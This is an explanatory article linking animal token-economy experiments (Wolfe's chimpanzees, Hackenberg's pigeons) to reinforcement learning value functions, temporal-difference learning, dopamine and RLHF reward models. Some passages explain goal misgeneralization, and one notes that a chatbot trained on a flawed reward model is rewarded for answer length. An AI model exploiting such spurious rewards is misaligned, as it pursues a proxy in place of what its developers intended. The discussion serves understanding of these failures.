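# Token economies, conditioned reinforcers and learned value in reinforcement learning systems

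## What tokens, value functions and reward models are

In a token economy, a person or an animal earns objects or points and later trades them for something else. Psychologists have set up token economies for chimpanzees, rats, pigeons and psychiatric patients. The subjects work for tokens that have no use of their own, so the tokens' value must come from experience. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, also depends on value learned from experience. Researchers in both fields want to know how that value forms and what happens to it when the reward it is based on changes or disappears.

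In the 1930s the psychologist John Wolfe put young chimpanzees at Yale in front of a machine with a heavy handle. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), each lift of the handle let the animal take one white poker chip, which it could drop into a second machine to get one grape. The chimpanzees worked for chips as readily as for grapes. When Wolfe loaded the first machine with brass slugs, which fitted the second machine's slot but got them nothing, they did no work.

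The grape is a primary reinforcer, an outcome that strengthens behavior without prior learning. The chip was initially neutral and became a conditioned reinforcer, also called a secondary reinforcer, only because Wolfe paired it with grapes. It is also a token, because the animal earns it, keeps it and later exchanges it. A tone that sounds just before food can be a conditioned reinforcer too, but it isn't a token because the animal can't keep or exchange it. Whatever a token buys is its backup reinforcer. A conditioned reinforcer with several different backups, such as money, is a generalized reinforcer. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner expected generalized reinforcers to be stronger and more durable than others, since the subject probably wants at least one of the things they buy at any given time. The idea is plausible, but DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned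 Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, called the evidence for it "surprisingly scant".

### Earning, exchanging and paying

In *Token Reinforcement*, Allen and Kupfer divide a token system into three schedules. The token-production schedule sets what the subject must do to earn a token. The exchange-production schedule sets what must happen before the subject may spend any tokens, which can be a wait or more work. The token-exchange schedule sets how many tokens each purchase requires.

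In an experiment by DeFulio and colleagues, pigeons pecked a key to light small lamps that served as tokens. Each peck lit one lamp, up to twelve. Once the first lamp was on, the pigeon could peck a second key to open an exchange period. The experimenters raised the number of pecks this required in steps from 1 to 100. During the exchange period, each peck turned off one lamp and delivered three seconds of access to grain or 0.8 milliliters of water.

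As the exchange period became more expensive to open, the birds saved more tokens before opening it. Arithmetic alone would favor this. If a token costs $p$ pecks, an exchange period costs $E$, an item costs $k$ tokens and the bird arrives with $n$ tokens, then each item costs

$$k\left(p + \frac{E}{n}\right)$$

pecks, leaving aside the peck that spends the token. With $p = 1$, $k = 1$ and $E = 100$, a bird that cashes in one token at a time pays 101 pecks per item, and a bird that waits for twelve pays a little over 9. A pigeon that goes on collecting lamps may look attached to its lamps when it is only spreading a fixed cost. For this reason experimenters have to know all three schedules before they can read anything into how hard an animal works for tokens or how many it hoards. *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand* treats the earning cost,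 the exchange cost, the token price and the number of free tokens as separate variables.

### The chimpanzee as a decision problem

Suppose the chimpanzee either has no chip or holds one. Reinforcement learning calls these two situations states. Without a chip, it can lift the handle or walk away. With a chip, it can buy a grape. Walking away or buying a grape ends the episode. Eating the grape counts as +1, the effort of lifting the handle counts as −0.1, and everything else, including getting the chip, counts as 0.

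These numbers are the reward. In reinforcement learning the training process supplies them, and the agent has no other standard of success. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, here "lift, then spend". The value function is a learned estimate of the return to expect from each state under the current policy:

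$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, holding a chip has a value of 1 because the grape comes next. Having no chip has a value of $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$. Walking away has a value of 0, so the agent lifts the handle. The chip brings a reward of 0 but has a value of 1, and this gap between reward and value is the formal counterpart of a conditioned reinforcer.

Many agents have separate networks for the policy, called the actor, and the value function, called the critic. Engineers use the critic's estimates to train the actor. An agent may also have a model of its surroundings, here the knowledge that handles yield chips and chips yield grapes. It can then recalculate a chip's value whenever a grape's value changes. An agent without such a model, called a model-free agent, has only cached values, which are stored estimates that change only through new experience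 of the states they belong to.

### A value function predicts reward and a reward model supplies it

Counting grapes is easy. Nobody has a comparable counter for whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, so developers train a second network to produce the number. This network is the reward model, and the usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. If $r$ is the network's score, $y^w$ the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y^l$ the rejected one, training minimizes

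$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so the judges need not give consistent absolute ratings. The finished network then hands a score to each new answer, and that score is the reward for training the chatbot. In the chimpanzee's case this would mean removing the grape counter, showing people pairs of film clips of the animal at work, and paying it whatever a network trained on their choices gives out.

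A reward model supplies the reward that a value function predicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the reward model as judging how good the whole answer is and the value function as estimating how much reward remains from the current point. The value function is trained on the current policy's own attempts, so its targets move as the policy changes, while the reward model is trained on a collection of human comparisons. If the value function's estimate is too high, the rewards that follow will tend to reveal the error. Training can't reveal the same error in the reward model, because the reward model's score is the measure of success, so correcting it takes new judgments from outside the training loop. The error also spreads to the value function, since reward models form the basis for computing value functions (*Foundations of Large Language Models*,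 2025).

A reward model also makes predictions, but about which answer people would prefer. A single network can serve as both reward model and value function, though ordinary reward models give meaningful scores only at the end of an answer. Halfway through, most of those tested in Nikulkov (2026), *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, picked the better of two answers about as often as chance would. Nikulkov added two terms to the training loss that push the score at every intermediate point toward the expected final score. In the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point reached 88.9%. One network trained this way could then fill both roles, which cut peak memory by 27% with no loss in the quality of the trained chatbot. Its score at the end of an answer is the reward, and its earlier scores are forecasts of that reward.

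Some current systems have no learned value function. Proximal Policy Optimization, the method that made RLHF popular, trains one alongside the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Lambert describes as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, instead compares several answers to the same prompt. This avoids problems specific to learned value functions, but a faulty reward can still cause problems.

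### Three ways learned value can fail

Suppose the grapes go bad, so that eating one now gives a reward of 0. The correct value of a chip falls to 0, and lifting the handle is no longer worth the effort. But a model-free agent still has a cached value of 1 for the chip, so it still values lifting at 0.8 and keeps doing it. The cached value is a stale value, one that was correct before the outcome changed and that the agent has not updated since. Each chip exchanged for a bad grape lowers the estimate. An agent with a model of the environment can correct it faster, provided it registers that the grapes have changed.

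Misattached value is wrong from the start, though it may look right throughout training. Every chip that bought a grape was white, so an agent could have attached the value to the color or to whatever makes the vending machine work. The two estimates agree as long as all good chips are white and all white chips are good, so more practice with the same chips will not distinguish them. The remedy is to add white chips that buy nothing and blue chips that buy grapes to the training. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for this kind of failure, in which a policy competently pursues, in a new situation, something that only coincided with the rewarded goal in training.

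The remaining failure comes from the reward function itself. Suppose a trainer, hoping to speed up learning, adds a reward of 0.5 for each chip. With bad grapes, lifting the handle now yields $-0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$, which is still better than walking away. The value function estimates this correctly, so further experience will not change the behavior. The chip now has value in its own right, and the only fix is to change the reward. Rigoli (2025) makes the same distinction in *On the origin of the reward function*, where an outcome is an end if the reward function assigns it a nonzero number, and can at most be a means to an end if the number is zero.

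If one network learns to assign value to the wrong thing, that thing can become the goal of another network trained on its scores. For example, if a reward model gives high scores to a feature that merely accompanied good answers, such as length, the chatbot trained on it is actually rewarded for length. Training the chatbot further makes the problem worse, and the repair has to start with the reward model.

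Nobody writes an animal's reward function, so researchers have to infer it from behavior. Rigoli argues that a cached value can enter that function, so that an animal comes to value a cue that once predicted food for its own sake. He acknowledges the objection that cached values are by definition not part of the reward function, but finds it too strict. The objection still has some force, because just after the food goes bad, an animal that values the cue for its own sake behaves the same as one that hasn't yet updated its estimate of the cue's value.

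### Four tests

The simplest evidence that a cue reinforces behavior is that an animal will learn something new to get it. The experimenter pairs a light with food, then introduces a lever that turns on the light but never delivers food. If the animal learns to press the lever, and presses more than animals that received the light and food separately, the pairing has made the light a conditioned reinforcer. Food can't have strengthened the pressing directly, because it never followed a press. However, the animal may still be pressing because it expects food after the light, so the test doesn't show whether the animal values the light for itself or only as a means to food. The test also works only briefly, because each light without food weakens the association between them.

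An animal earning tokens in an ordinary token system is weaker evidence that the tokens themselves are reinforcing, since the food does eventually arrive. In *Rats' choices with token stimuli in concurrent variable-interval schedules*, rats slightly preferred a lever whose token lights stayed off to one whose lights came on. The lights seem to have mainly signaled how near the food was and how much was coming.

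Devaluation tests whether behavior depends on the outcome's current value. The experimenter reduces the food's value, by feeding the animal to satiety or by pairing the food with illness, and then measures responding without delivering any food, so that the animal cannot relearn during the test. If responding drops, the animal was in some way using the food's current value. If it persists, Rigoli concludes that the cue has become valuable as such, but a stored value that has not been updated would produce the same result. Responding can also persist because the animal has not yet learned that the food is worth less to it in its new state. In a study by Bernard Balleine that Rigoli describes, rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When no food followed the presses, rats that had since eaten their fill pressed as often as hungry ones. Once food did follow, the full rats stopped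 within a few trials. They had never before eaten that food while full.

We learn little about a generalized token by devaluing one backup reinforcer, because the token can still be exchanged for another. Andrade (2017) gave pigeons free food outside the sessions but restricted their water. The birds kept earning tokens that could be exchanged for either, and spent them on water.

An experimenter can freeze an artificial agent's learning and edit the reward directly, so a clean devaluation test is easy to run. The result is often known in advance, though, because a purely model-free agent with learning switched off must behave as before unless its inputs reflect the change. It is more informative to measure how much new experience the agent needs to recover once learning resumes.

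That measurement is close to extinction, in which the subject repeatedly encounters the cue or token without reward. Stale value should fade during extinction, but a fixed bonus like the trainer's 0.5 should not, so extinction can distinguish two cases that devaluation cannot. Conditioned reinforcers in animals do fade, according to Rigoli, which suggests that if they are ends at all, experience can weaken them. Slow fading is hard to interpret because it could result from slow learning. A faded response may also return, since extinguished responses to a cue can reappear in a different chamber or after time has passed. Whether conditioned reinforcers recover in the same way is an open question.

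A surplus test makes additional tokens useless without making the backup reinforcer less attractive. If the vending machine closes after twenty grapes, the twenty-first chip buys nothing, so an agent that wants chips only for grapes should stop at twenty. An agent that collects a bonus per chip should continue. However, an agent that does not track how many chips it holds should also continue, and an animal that suspects the machine may reopen tomorrow has reason to do the same.

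Wolfe came close to running this test. One of his chimpanzees, Moos, almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes when he started with no chips, and once took 185 chips. When he was given 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it 13 times. Natural History attributes this to his financial reserves, and the result is evidence against the idea that he wanted chips without limit. But that gave him only 43 chips in total, far fewer than he usually collected when he started with none, so the number he held cannot be the whole explanation. The 30 chips were also not a true surplus, since nothing in the account suggests that he could not have spent more.

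## How learning rules give a token its value

Moos lifted the handle far less often when he already held thirty chips. Whether that was sensible depends on what a chip should have been worth to an animal with his history. Learning theorists have written rules for calculating this value. The rules also determine which failures to expect from an agent that follows them. The token's value may be out of date, the agent may attach value to the wrong thing, or it may value the token for its own sake.

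### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule to explain a result called blocking. An animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents a light together with the tone before the same food. The animal learns almost nothing about the light, even though food now follows the light as reliably as it follows the tone. Pairing a signal with food is therefore not enough to produce learning. On Rescorla and Wagner's account, an animal learns only when something surprises it, and here the tone already leads it to expect the food.

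Their rule for the change in a cue's strength after one trial is

$$\Delta V_A = \alpha_A\,\beta\,(R - V_{\text{total}})$$

$V_A$ is the associative strength of cue A, or how strongly the animal expects food because of that cue. $R$ is the most strength that the food can support, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the summed strength of all the cues present on the trial. The difference in brackets, $R - V_{\text{total}}$, is the surprise. $\alpha_A$ is how noticeable cue A is, $\beta$ is how strongly that food drives learning, and their product is the learning rate. With a single cue, $R = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.5, strength rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, closing half the remaining gap each time. In the blocking experiment, the tone has already reached 1 when the light first appears, so the surprise is 0 and the light gains no strength.

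The rule is a poor fit for tokens because it treats a whole trial as one moment, while a chimpanzee earns a chip at one time and gets the grape at another. If the chip and the vending machine count as two cues in one trial, the rule divides the grape's value between them, equally if they are equally noticeable, regardless of which came first. If earning the chip counts as its own trial, no food arrives in that trial, so $R$ is 0 and the chip never gains strength. But real animals do come to respond to a cue that has only ever preceded another cue, which psychologists call second-order conditioning.

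### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning, developed in the early 1980s, breaks the trial into steps and updates each step's estimate from the next one:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

$S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $V(S_t)$ is the agent's current estimate of its value, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward received on moving to the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The prediction error $\delta_t$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the previous state. The middle term, $\gamma V(S_{t+1})$, is an addition to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It makes the error positive when the new state's discounted value exceeds the previous state's value, even if the reward on that step is 0.

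Temporal-difference learning corrects an earlier guess about value using a later one, which Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, compares to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The later guess is usually better because it comes with one piece of real data, the reward that has just arrived. A set of estimates is correct exactly when the value of every state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent can therefore work toward correct values by reducing local violations of this condition, without storing the whole history of each trial until the food comes.

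In an example chain with two links, holding a token (T) leads to an exchange point (E), which leads to food worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the estimated values of T and E both start at 0. On every trial, the agent updates its estimate for T when it moves to E, then updates its estimate for E when it gets the food.

On trial one, the agent moves from T to E, where it expects nothing yet, so the error is 0 and T's value stays at 0. Then food arrives, the error is 1, and E's value rises to 0.5. On trial two, the step from T to E produces an error of $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, and T's value rises by half of that, to 0.225. E's value then rises to 0.75. The left half of the table shows later trials. The right half starts from fully learned values and sets the food's worth to 0, as discussed below in the case of spoiled food.

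| Trials completed | E, good food | T, good food | E, spoiled food | T, spoiled food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.731 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With good food, E follows the Rescorla-Wagner series exactly because food comes right after it. T lags behind because its updates depend on the value E has already gained. T settles at 0.9, the food's value discounted for one step of delay. If the machine accepted tokens only half the time, E would hover around 0.5 and T around 0.45.

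The rule also covers second-order conditioning. Suppose the agent has already learned that E is worth 1, and T is then introduced on trials where it leads to E but no food follows. T's value rises to 0.45 on the first trial, even though T has never led to food. It stays at 0.45 on the second trial, then falls to 0.34 and 0.225 on the next two because E is also losing value. Animals show the same rise and fall, so experimenters who want the effect to last include some trials with food.

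### The adaptive critic

Temporal-difference learning first drew attention as part of a control program. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson built a system that balanced a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. Because this signal often came long after the push that caused the failure, they gave the system two parts. One chose the pushes, and the other, the adaptive critic, learned to predict failure and scored each push by whether failure looked more or less likely afterward.

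Barto splits the critic's score into the reward itself, which he calls primary reinforcement, and $\gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$, which he identifies with secondary, or conditioned, reinforcement. The psychologist Clark Hull had suggested in 1943 that conditioned reinforcement passes backward from the goal, which would explain how animals learn across long delays. In computing, Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had already adjusted its evaluation of a position according to its evaluation of the next one.

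In this formula, secondary reinforcement is a change in value, so it can fall to zero while the token keeps its value. Suppose the agent starts in a state S, where it can lift a handle to get the token T, and ignore the effort of lifting. If T is already worth 0.9 and the agent has never lifted the handle, the first lift produces an error of $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0 = 0.81$. This error strengthens lifting, though no food has come yet. After enough practice, S is worth 0.81, and the same lift produces an error of 0. The token is still worth 0.9, but the agent learns nothing more from getting it. Testing whether a token will establish a new response therefore measures something different from testing how long an animal keeps up an old one.

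### What dopamine adds

The main biological evidence for these learning rules comes from dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release widely in the brain. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from such neurons in monkeys in the 1980s and early 1990s. The neurons fired in a burst when food came unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably preceded the food, the burst came at the cue instead, and if the food then failed to arrive, firing dipped below its usual rate. The prediction error in the worked example shifts earlier in the same way. On the first trial, all of it occurs at the food, and by the third, most of the remaining error occurs one step earlier.

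Later work has found the shift repeatedly. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that in 14 rats, the dopamine response to a food pellet shrank over conditioning sessions as the response to its cue grew, with no significant change for a cue that never brought food. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which the responses of monkey neurons closely followed the temporal-difference error, computed from the sum of several future rewards. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested causation by using light to trigger dopamine bursts in rats when an expected reward failed to come. The rats kept responding when they would normally have given up, so an artificial error signal can apparently sustain a learned response that no longer earns a reward.

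The match has limits. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on food or sugar water and then choose between them. Dopamine release for the unwanted option fell quickly and recovered when the rats were hungry again, whereas a signal based only on cached values should have been slow to change. Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in worth, and Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, review evidence that the signal supports much more than the transfer of a quantity of value to a cue. According to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, dopamine also drives the response to a cue directly, not only through learning.

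Researchers also question whether learning depends on the number of trials. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards come further apart, and that the total training time they needed stayed the same across a twenty-fold difference in the number of experiences. A fixed learning rate of 0.5 per trial would not produce this result. Some researchers go further and propose that animals learn backward, starting from a reward and working out what tends to precede it. In an experiment by Qian and colleagues, unannounced free food weakened a learned cue more than free food announced by another cue did. They took this as support for forward prediction, but *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* counters that the two cues may have come to share one representation, which would protect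 the original association. The brain very probably computes something like a prediction error when it assigns value to cues, but there is much weaker evidence that it stores the result only as a number, without information about the food the cue predicts.

### When the food goes bad

Suppose the agent has finished learning, with E at 1 and T at 0.9. The food then loses all its value because the agent eats it in another room, with no token or exchange point in sight, and finds it foul. A model-free agent's cached values for E and T don't change, so it will work as hard for the next token as before. An agent that plans with a model follows the chain to the food, computes $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ and doesn't work for the token.

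Once the model-free agent goes through the chain again, its values fall in the order in which they rose. In the first trial in the right half of the table, the agent carries its token to the exchange point, gets worthless food, and cuts E from 1 to 0.5. T stays at 0.9 because E was still 1 when the agent updated T, so T begins to fall only on the second trial. The decision to lift the handle is a step further back, so the first negative error doesn't reach it until the third trial, and each extra link in the chain would delay it by another trial. Engineers can shorten this lag with eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states that let one error correct the values of several states at once, but the agent still has to go through the chain again.

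During the decline, the agent values the token more than the exchange it leads to (0.675 against 0.25 after two trials). This never happens while the values are rising, and it must be an error if the token can only be used at the exchange. Researchers can read an artificial agent's estimates directly, and a reversal like this is a sign that the token's value has not yet adjusted to the fall in the exchange's value.

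Planning can fix this problem, but it takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues point out in *Predictive representations* (2024) that practical planners often search only from the current state and use learned values to guide the search. Such an agent still has to look all the way to the food to get the right value. If it looks one step ahead from T and then uses the cached value of E, it gets $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, the same outdated value as before.

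Caching and planning also improve at different speeds. After a single rewarded trial, an agent with a model can have learned both links of the chain and value T at 0.9, while the cached value of T is still 0. After a hundred trials, the cached value is just as accurate and takes far less computation to use. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. If so, long practice should shift control toward cached values and increase the risk of acting on stale ones.

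### The successor representation

An agent can also cache something other than value. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each future state, with later visits discounted. If $M(s, s')$ is that expected discounted occupancy of state $s'$ starting from $s$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$, then

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\,R(s')$$

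In the token example, let F denote the state of having the food. From T the agent reaches E on the next step and F on the step after, so $M(T,E) = 1$ and $M(T,F) = 0.9$. Only F carries reward, so the token is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, the same as before. The agent can learn these occupancies with the temporal-difference rule by treating each arrival at a state as a reward of 1. $M(T,F)$ then climbs through 0, 0.225 and 0.45, the same values as in the table.

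If the food goes bad, the agent replaces $R(F)$ with 0 and the token's value immediately becomes $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, with no planning or further trips through the chain. According to *Reward Bases*, recomputing values after a change in reward is trivial once the occupancies are stored. If instead the food stays good but the vending machine breaks, and the agent finds this out while standing at the machine without a token, the token keeps its full value. $M(T,F)$ is still 0.9 because the agent has not been in T since the breakdown. So this agent adjusts immediately to spoiled food but not to a broken machine. A purely model-free agent would adjust immediately to neither, and one that plans all the way to the food would adjust to both.

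Ordinary devaluation experiments change only the reward, so they can't separate an animal that plans from one that caches occupancies. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with people that could separate the two strategies. As Carvalho and colleagues describe it, participants first learned two sequences of three images, one ending in \$10 and the other in \$1. In a second phase, they saw only the later part of each sequence, which had changed in one of two ways. In the reward condition, the two final images swapped payoffs. In the transition condition, the final images kept their payoffs, but each middle image now led to the other sequence's final image. Participants then chose between the two starting images, which they had not seen since the change. The right choice was the same in both conditions, because the sequence that used to end in \$1 now ended in \$10.

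According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, psychologists had traditionally read success after a change in either payoffs or transitions as a sign of planning. A planner should do equally well in both conditions, and an agent with only cached values should fail in both. Participants adjusted their choices in both but did significantly better when the payoffs had changed. Neither planning alone nor the successor representation alone predicts this, and the researchers concluded that people use a mixture of the two.

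A planner could produce the same gap if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which uses a version of the task, simulates such an agent with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Momennejad and colleagues tested this explanation with a further condition in which participants chose their own route. People who have learned to avoid a poorly rewarded state rarely visit it, so it barely figures in their stored occupancies. If that state then becomes highly rewarding, a planner that learns quickly about rewards should adapt, because only a reward has changed. Participants did about as poorly in this condition as when the transitions had changed, which counts against the explanation. A person may therefore respond sensibly to information about what a token buys but miss information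 about whether, or where, anyone will accept it.

### Why value is not reward

In each of these schemes, once learning has finished, the token's value is exactly the value of what it buys, discounted for delay. The reward on the step from T to E is 0, so under the consistency condition the value of T must be 0.9 times the value of E, which comes from the food, and the token adds no value of its own. Barto similarly divides the critic into a fixed part, which assigns primary reinforcement, and an adaptive part, which learns to predict it. Experience changes only the adaptive part. In an animal, evolution supplies the fixed part.

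A token can strengthen behavior as a reward does, because the critic's output trains the actor, but secondary reinforcement alone can't sustain that behavior. Consider an agent that can repeatedly pick up and drop a token. If the value of S, the state without the token, is 0.81 and the value of T, the state with it, is 0.9, picking the token up produces an error of 0, and dropping it produces $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171$. Repeating the cycle therefore only discourages the agent from dropping the token.

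Standard algorithms use the value estimate to predict reward and to direct learning, without adding it to the reward. If the agent also received a state's estimated value as extra reward on arriving there, E would still be worth 1, since only the food follows it. T would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, and S would be worth $1.9 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 3.61$. The agent would value states more the further they were from the food, and a token would be worth nearly twice the meal it bought.

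Ordinary value learning therefore predicts stale value that experience gradually corrects. It can also produce misattached value, though not in the two-state example, where the agent keeps a separate entry for every state. When there are too many states for a table, an agent has to estimate value from features that states share, which engineers call function approximation. In the simplest version, each feature has a weight, and the value of a state is the sum of the weights of the features present, as in the Rescorla-Wagner sum over cues.

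Suppose again that the good chips are all white and all fit the slot, and that the agent updates its weight for color four times as fast as its weight for fit. Both weights start at 0 and receive the same errors, so when they add up to 0.9, the weight for color is 0.72 and the weight for fit is 0.18. Every prediction in training is now correct, but the agent would value a white chip too large for the slot at 0.72 and a blue chip that fits at 0.18. If it tried to spend both new kinds often enough, the weights would settle at 0 for color and 0.9 for fit. Neural networks also learn some features more easily than others, although nobody sets the speeds by hand.

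Poor perception can also distort the estimate. An agent that can't tell whether the machine is open will give every token the same average value, too high when the machine is shut and too low when it is open. Barto therefore says that convergence to correct predictions depends on a regular enough environment and rich enough sensory input.

None of these errors makes the token an end in itself. That happens only if something adds the token to the reward, as the trainer's bonus did. Rigoli thinks that animals do this unaided, and suggests that the ability may have evolved because it simplifies decisions. An animal that values the cue for itself need not plan all the way to the food. This hypothesis is coherent, but it requires adding a mechanism to temporal-difference learning that copies a learned value into the reward function a planner uses.

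## What animals do with tokens

If a token is worth only what it buys, less a discount for the wait, an animal should work almost as hard for tokens as for food and ignore worthless tokens. Most animals in experiments since the 1930s have behaved roughly this way. Some have misjudged tokens, or handed over worthless ones, in ways the food alone does not explain. Even the results that fit this prediction do not show whether tokens reinforce behavior or only signal food.

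### Wolfe's and Cowles's chimpanzees

Three of Wolfe's chimpanzees lifted a weight about equally well for tokens or food, and a fourth did better for food, according to *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange* (De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues, 2019). The popular account, in which the chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes, leaves out this fourth animal. In 1937 John Cowles tested whether tokens would also support learning. His two chimpanzees quickly learned to pick the rewarded option whether the reward was food or tokens, but one of them did better overall with food. No animal in either experiment did better with tokens. Discounting predicts a small shortfall with tokens because the food comes later, but these groups are too small to show how large the shortfall is.

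The chimpanzees learned by experience which tokens had value. When Wolfe first threw white chips and worthless brass slugs on the floor, they grabbed both with equal enthusiasm. Within a few days, according to Natural History, they were stealing white chips from one another and ignoring the slugs.

Wolfe's chimpanzees differed in how long they would wait to spend their chips. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip at once, but stopped working when he had to hold his chips for an hour. Moos and Bimba would earn chips that they couldn't spend until the next day. But when Wolfe set the vending machine to deliver a grape several minutes after the chip went in, Moos seized the machine and shook it. He had probably learned to expect a grape immediately after inserting a chip. Total delay alone doesn't explain his reaction, because he tolerated the much longer overnight wait.

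Wolfe also tested whether the animals preferred the tokens that suited their current needs. According to DeFulio and colleagues, he deprived three chimpanzees of food or water for 16 hours, switching between the two every couple of days, and offered them black chips for peanuts and yellow chips for water. All three generally chose the chips for whatever they lacked. They may have thought ahead to the peanuts or the water. But with so much practice in both conditions, they could also have learned one set of token values for when they were hungry and another for when they were thirsty, and those cached values would be enough to explain their choices.

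A story about a chimpanzee called Bula is harder to explain that way. In a different arrangement, a yellow chip bought a ride back to the living quarters on the experimenter's shoulders. While Bula was buying grapes, the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged around it, took a yellow chip to the slot by the door and jumped on his back. She had presumably never practiced using a chip to get away from a rat. However, this is only one anecdote, and it comes from a magazine.

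### Slow starts and savings

In Kelleher (1958), *Fixed-ratio schedules of conditioned reinforcement with chimpanzees*, chimpanzees pressed for tokens that they later traded for food. The tokens came on a fixed-ratio schedule, which means that each one required a set number of presses. The animals paused for a long time after food and then pressed fast and steadily until the next food delivery. This pattern suggests that the tokens did not all strengthen pressing equally. If they had, the animals should have pressed about as fast at the start of a run as at the end.

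Moos had done the opposite, lifting Wolfe's handle fastest in the first minute and slowing down as his chips piled up. The exchange rule may explain the difference. When an animal must earn a set number of tokens before spending any, each token it earns brings food closer. Moos had no such number to reach, so a bigger pile only meant he already had plenty to spend.

Pigeons in the laboratory of Timothy Hackenberg, a co-author of the work by DeFulio and colleagues, behaved more like Kelleher's chimpanzees. They took longer to start pecking for their first token than to start pecking for the exchange period once they had tokens. Both delays grew when the exchange period took more pecks to open, and the birds also pecked for it more slowly. The number of pecks needed to open the exchange period therefore affected their work before they had earned any tokens. A chain of learned values would produce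 this effect, because making the last step require more work reduces the value of all the steps before it.

Pigeons also saved up more tokens before opening the exchange when opening it took more pecks, as they should if they are spreading those pecks over more items. In a 2008 experiment, Rachelle Yankelevitz, Christopher Bullock and Hackenberg found that pigeons saved fewer tokens when each token took more pecks to earn. Spreading the exchange pecks doesn't predict this, because going from five tokens to six saves the same number of exchange pecks per item however many pecks it takes to earn a token. But when each token takes more pecks, each extra one delays the meal for longer, so an impatient bird should exchange its tokens sooner.

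The pigeons also saved much less when they couldn't see their tokens. DeFulio and colleagues ran some conditions in which the token lamps never came on. Each peck still earned a credit that the bird could exchange, but the only signal was a tone lasting a tenth of a second. The comparison was with conditions that had the same prices and working lamps.

Some chimpanzees have saved tokens even when exchanging them one at a time took no extra work. In 2001 Cláudia Sousa and Tetsuro Matsuzawa rewarded chimpanzees with tokens for matching tasks, in which the animal sees a sample and chooses the item that goes with it. The chimpanzees remained accurate when tokens replaced food, and they learned a new matching task with tokens as their only immediate reward. They also began to collect several tokens before exchanging them, though nobody required it.

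*Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations* (Beran and Parrish, 2021) reviews a harder test of saving, in which a pile of food or tokens keeps growing until the animal takes something from it. Chimpanzees held out equally long for both, and capuchin monkeys ended up with more food than tokens, although tokens might be expected to be easier to leave alone because they can't be eaten. Either the tokens were about as tempting as food or waiting for them seemed less worthwhile, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

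### Tokens that buy both food and water

Wolfe never offered a chip that could be exchanged for either peanuts or water. Two experiments in 1966 tested for generalized reinforcement in animals and found only weak, temporary effects, perhaps because the generalized stimulus appeared briefly and was gone by the time the reward arrived. To avoid this problem, DeFulio and colleagues used lamps that stayed lit until the bird exchanged them. Their six pigeons could exchange green lamps for grain, red lamps for water and white lamps for either. The food and water sides of the chamber were active in turn. The birds could earn green lamps only on the food side and red lamps only on the water side, but they could earn white lamps on whichever side was active.

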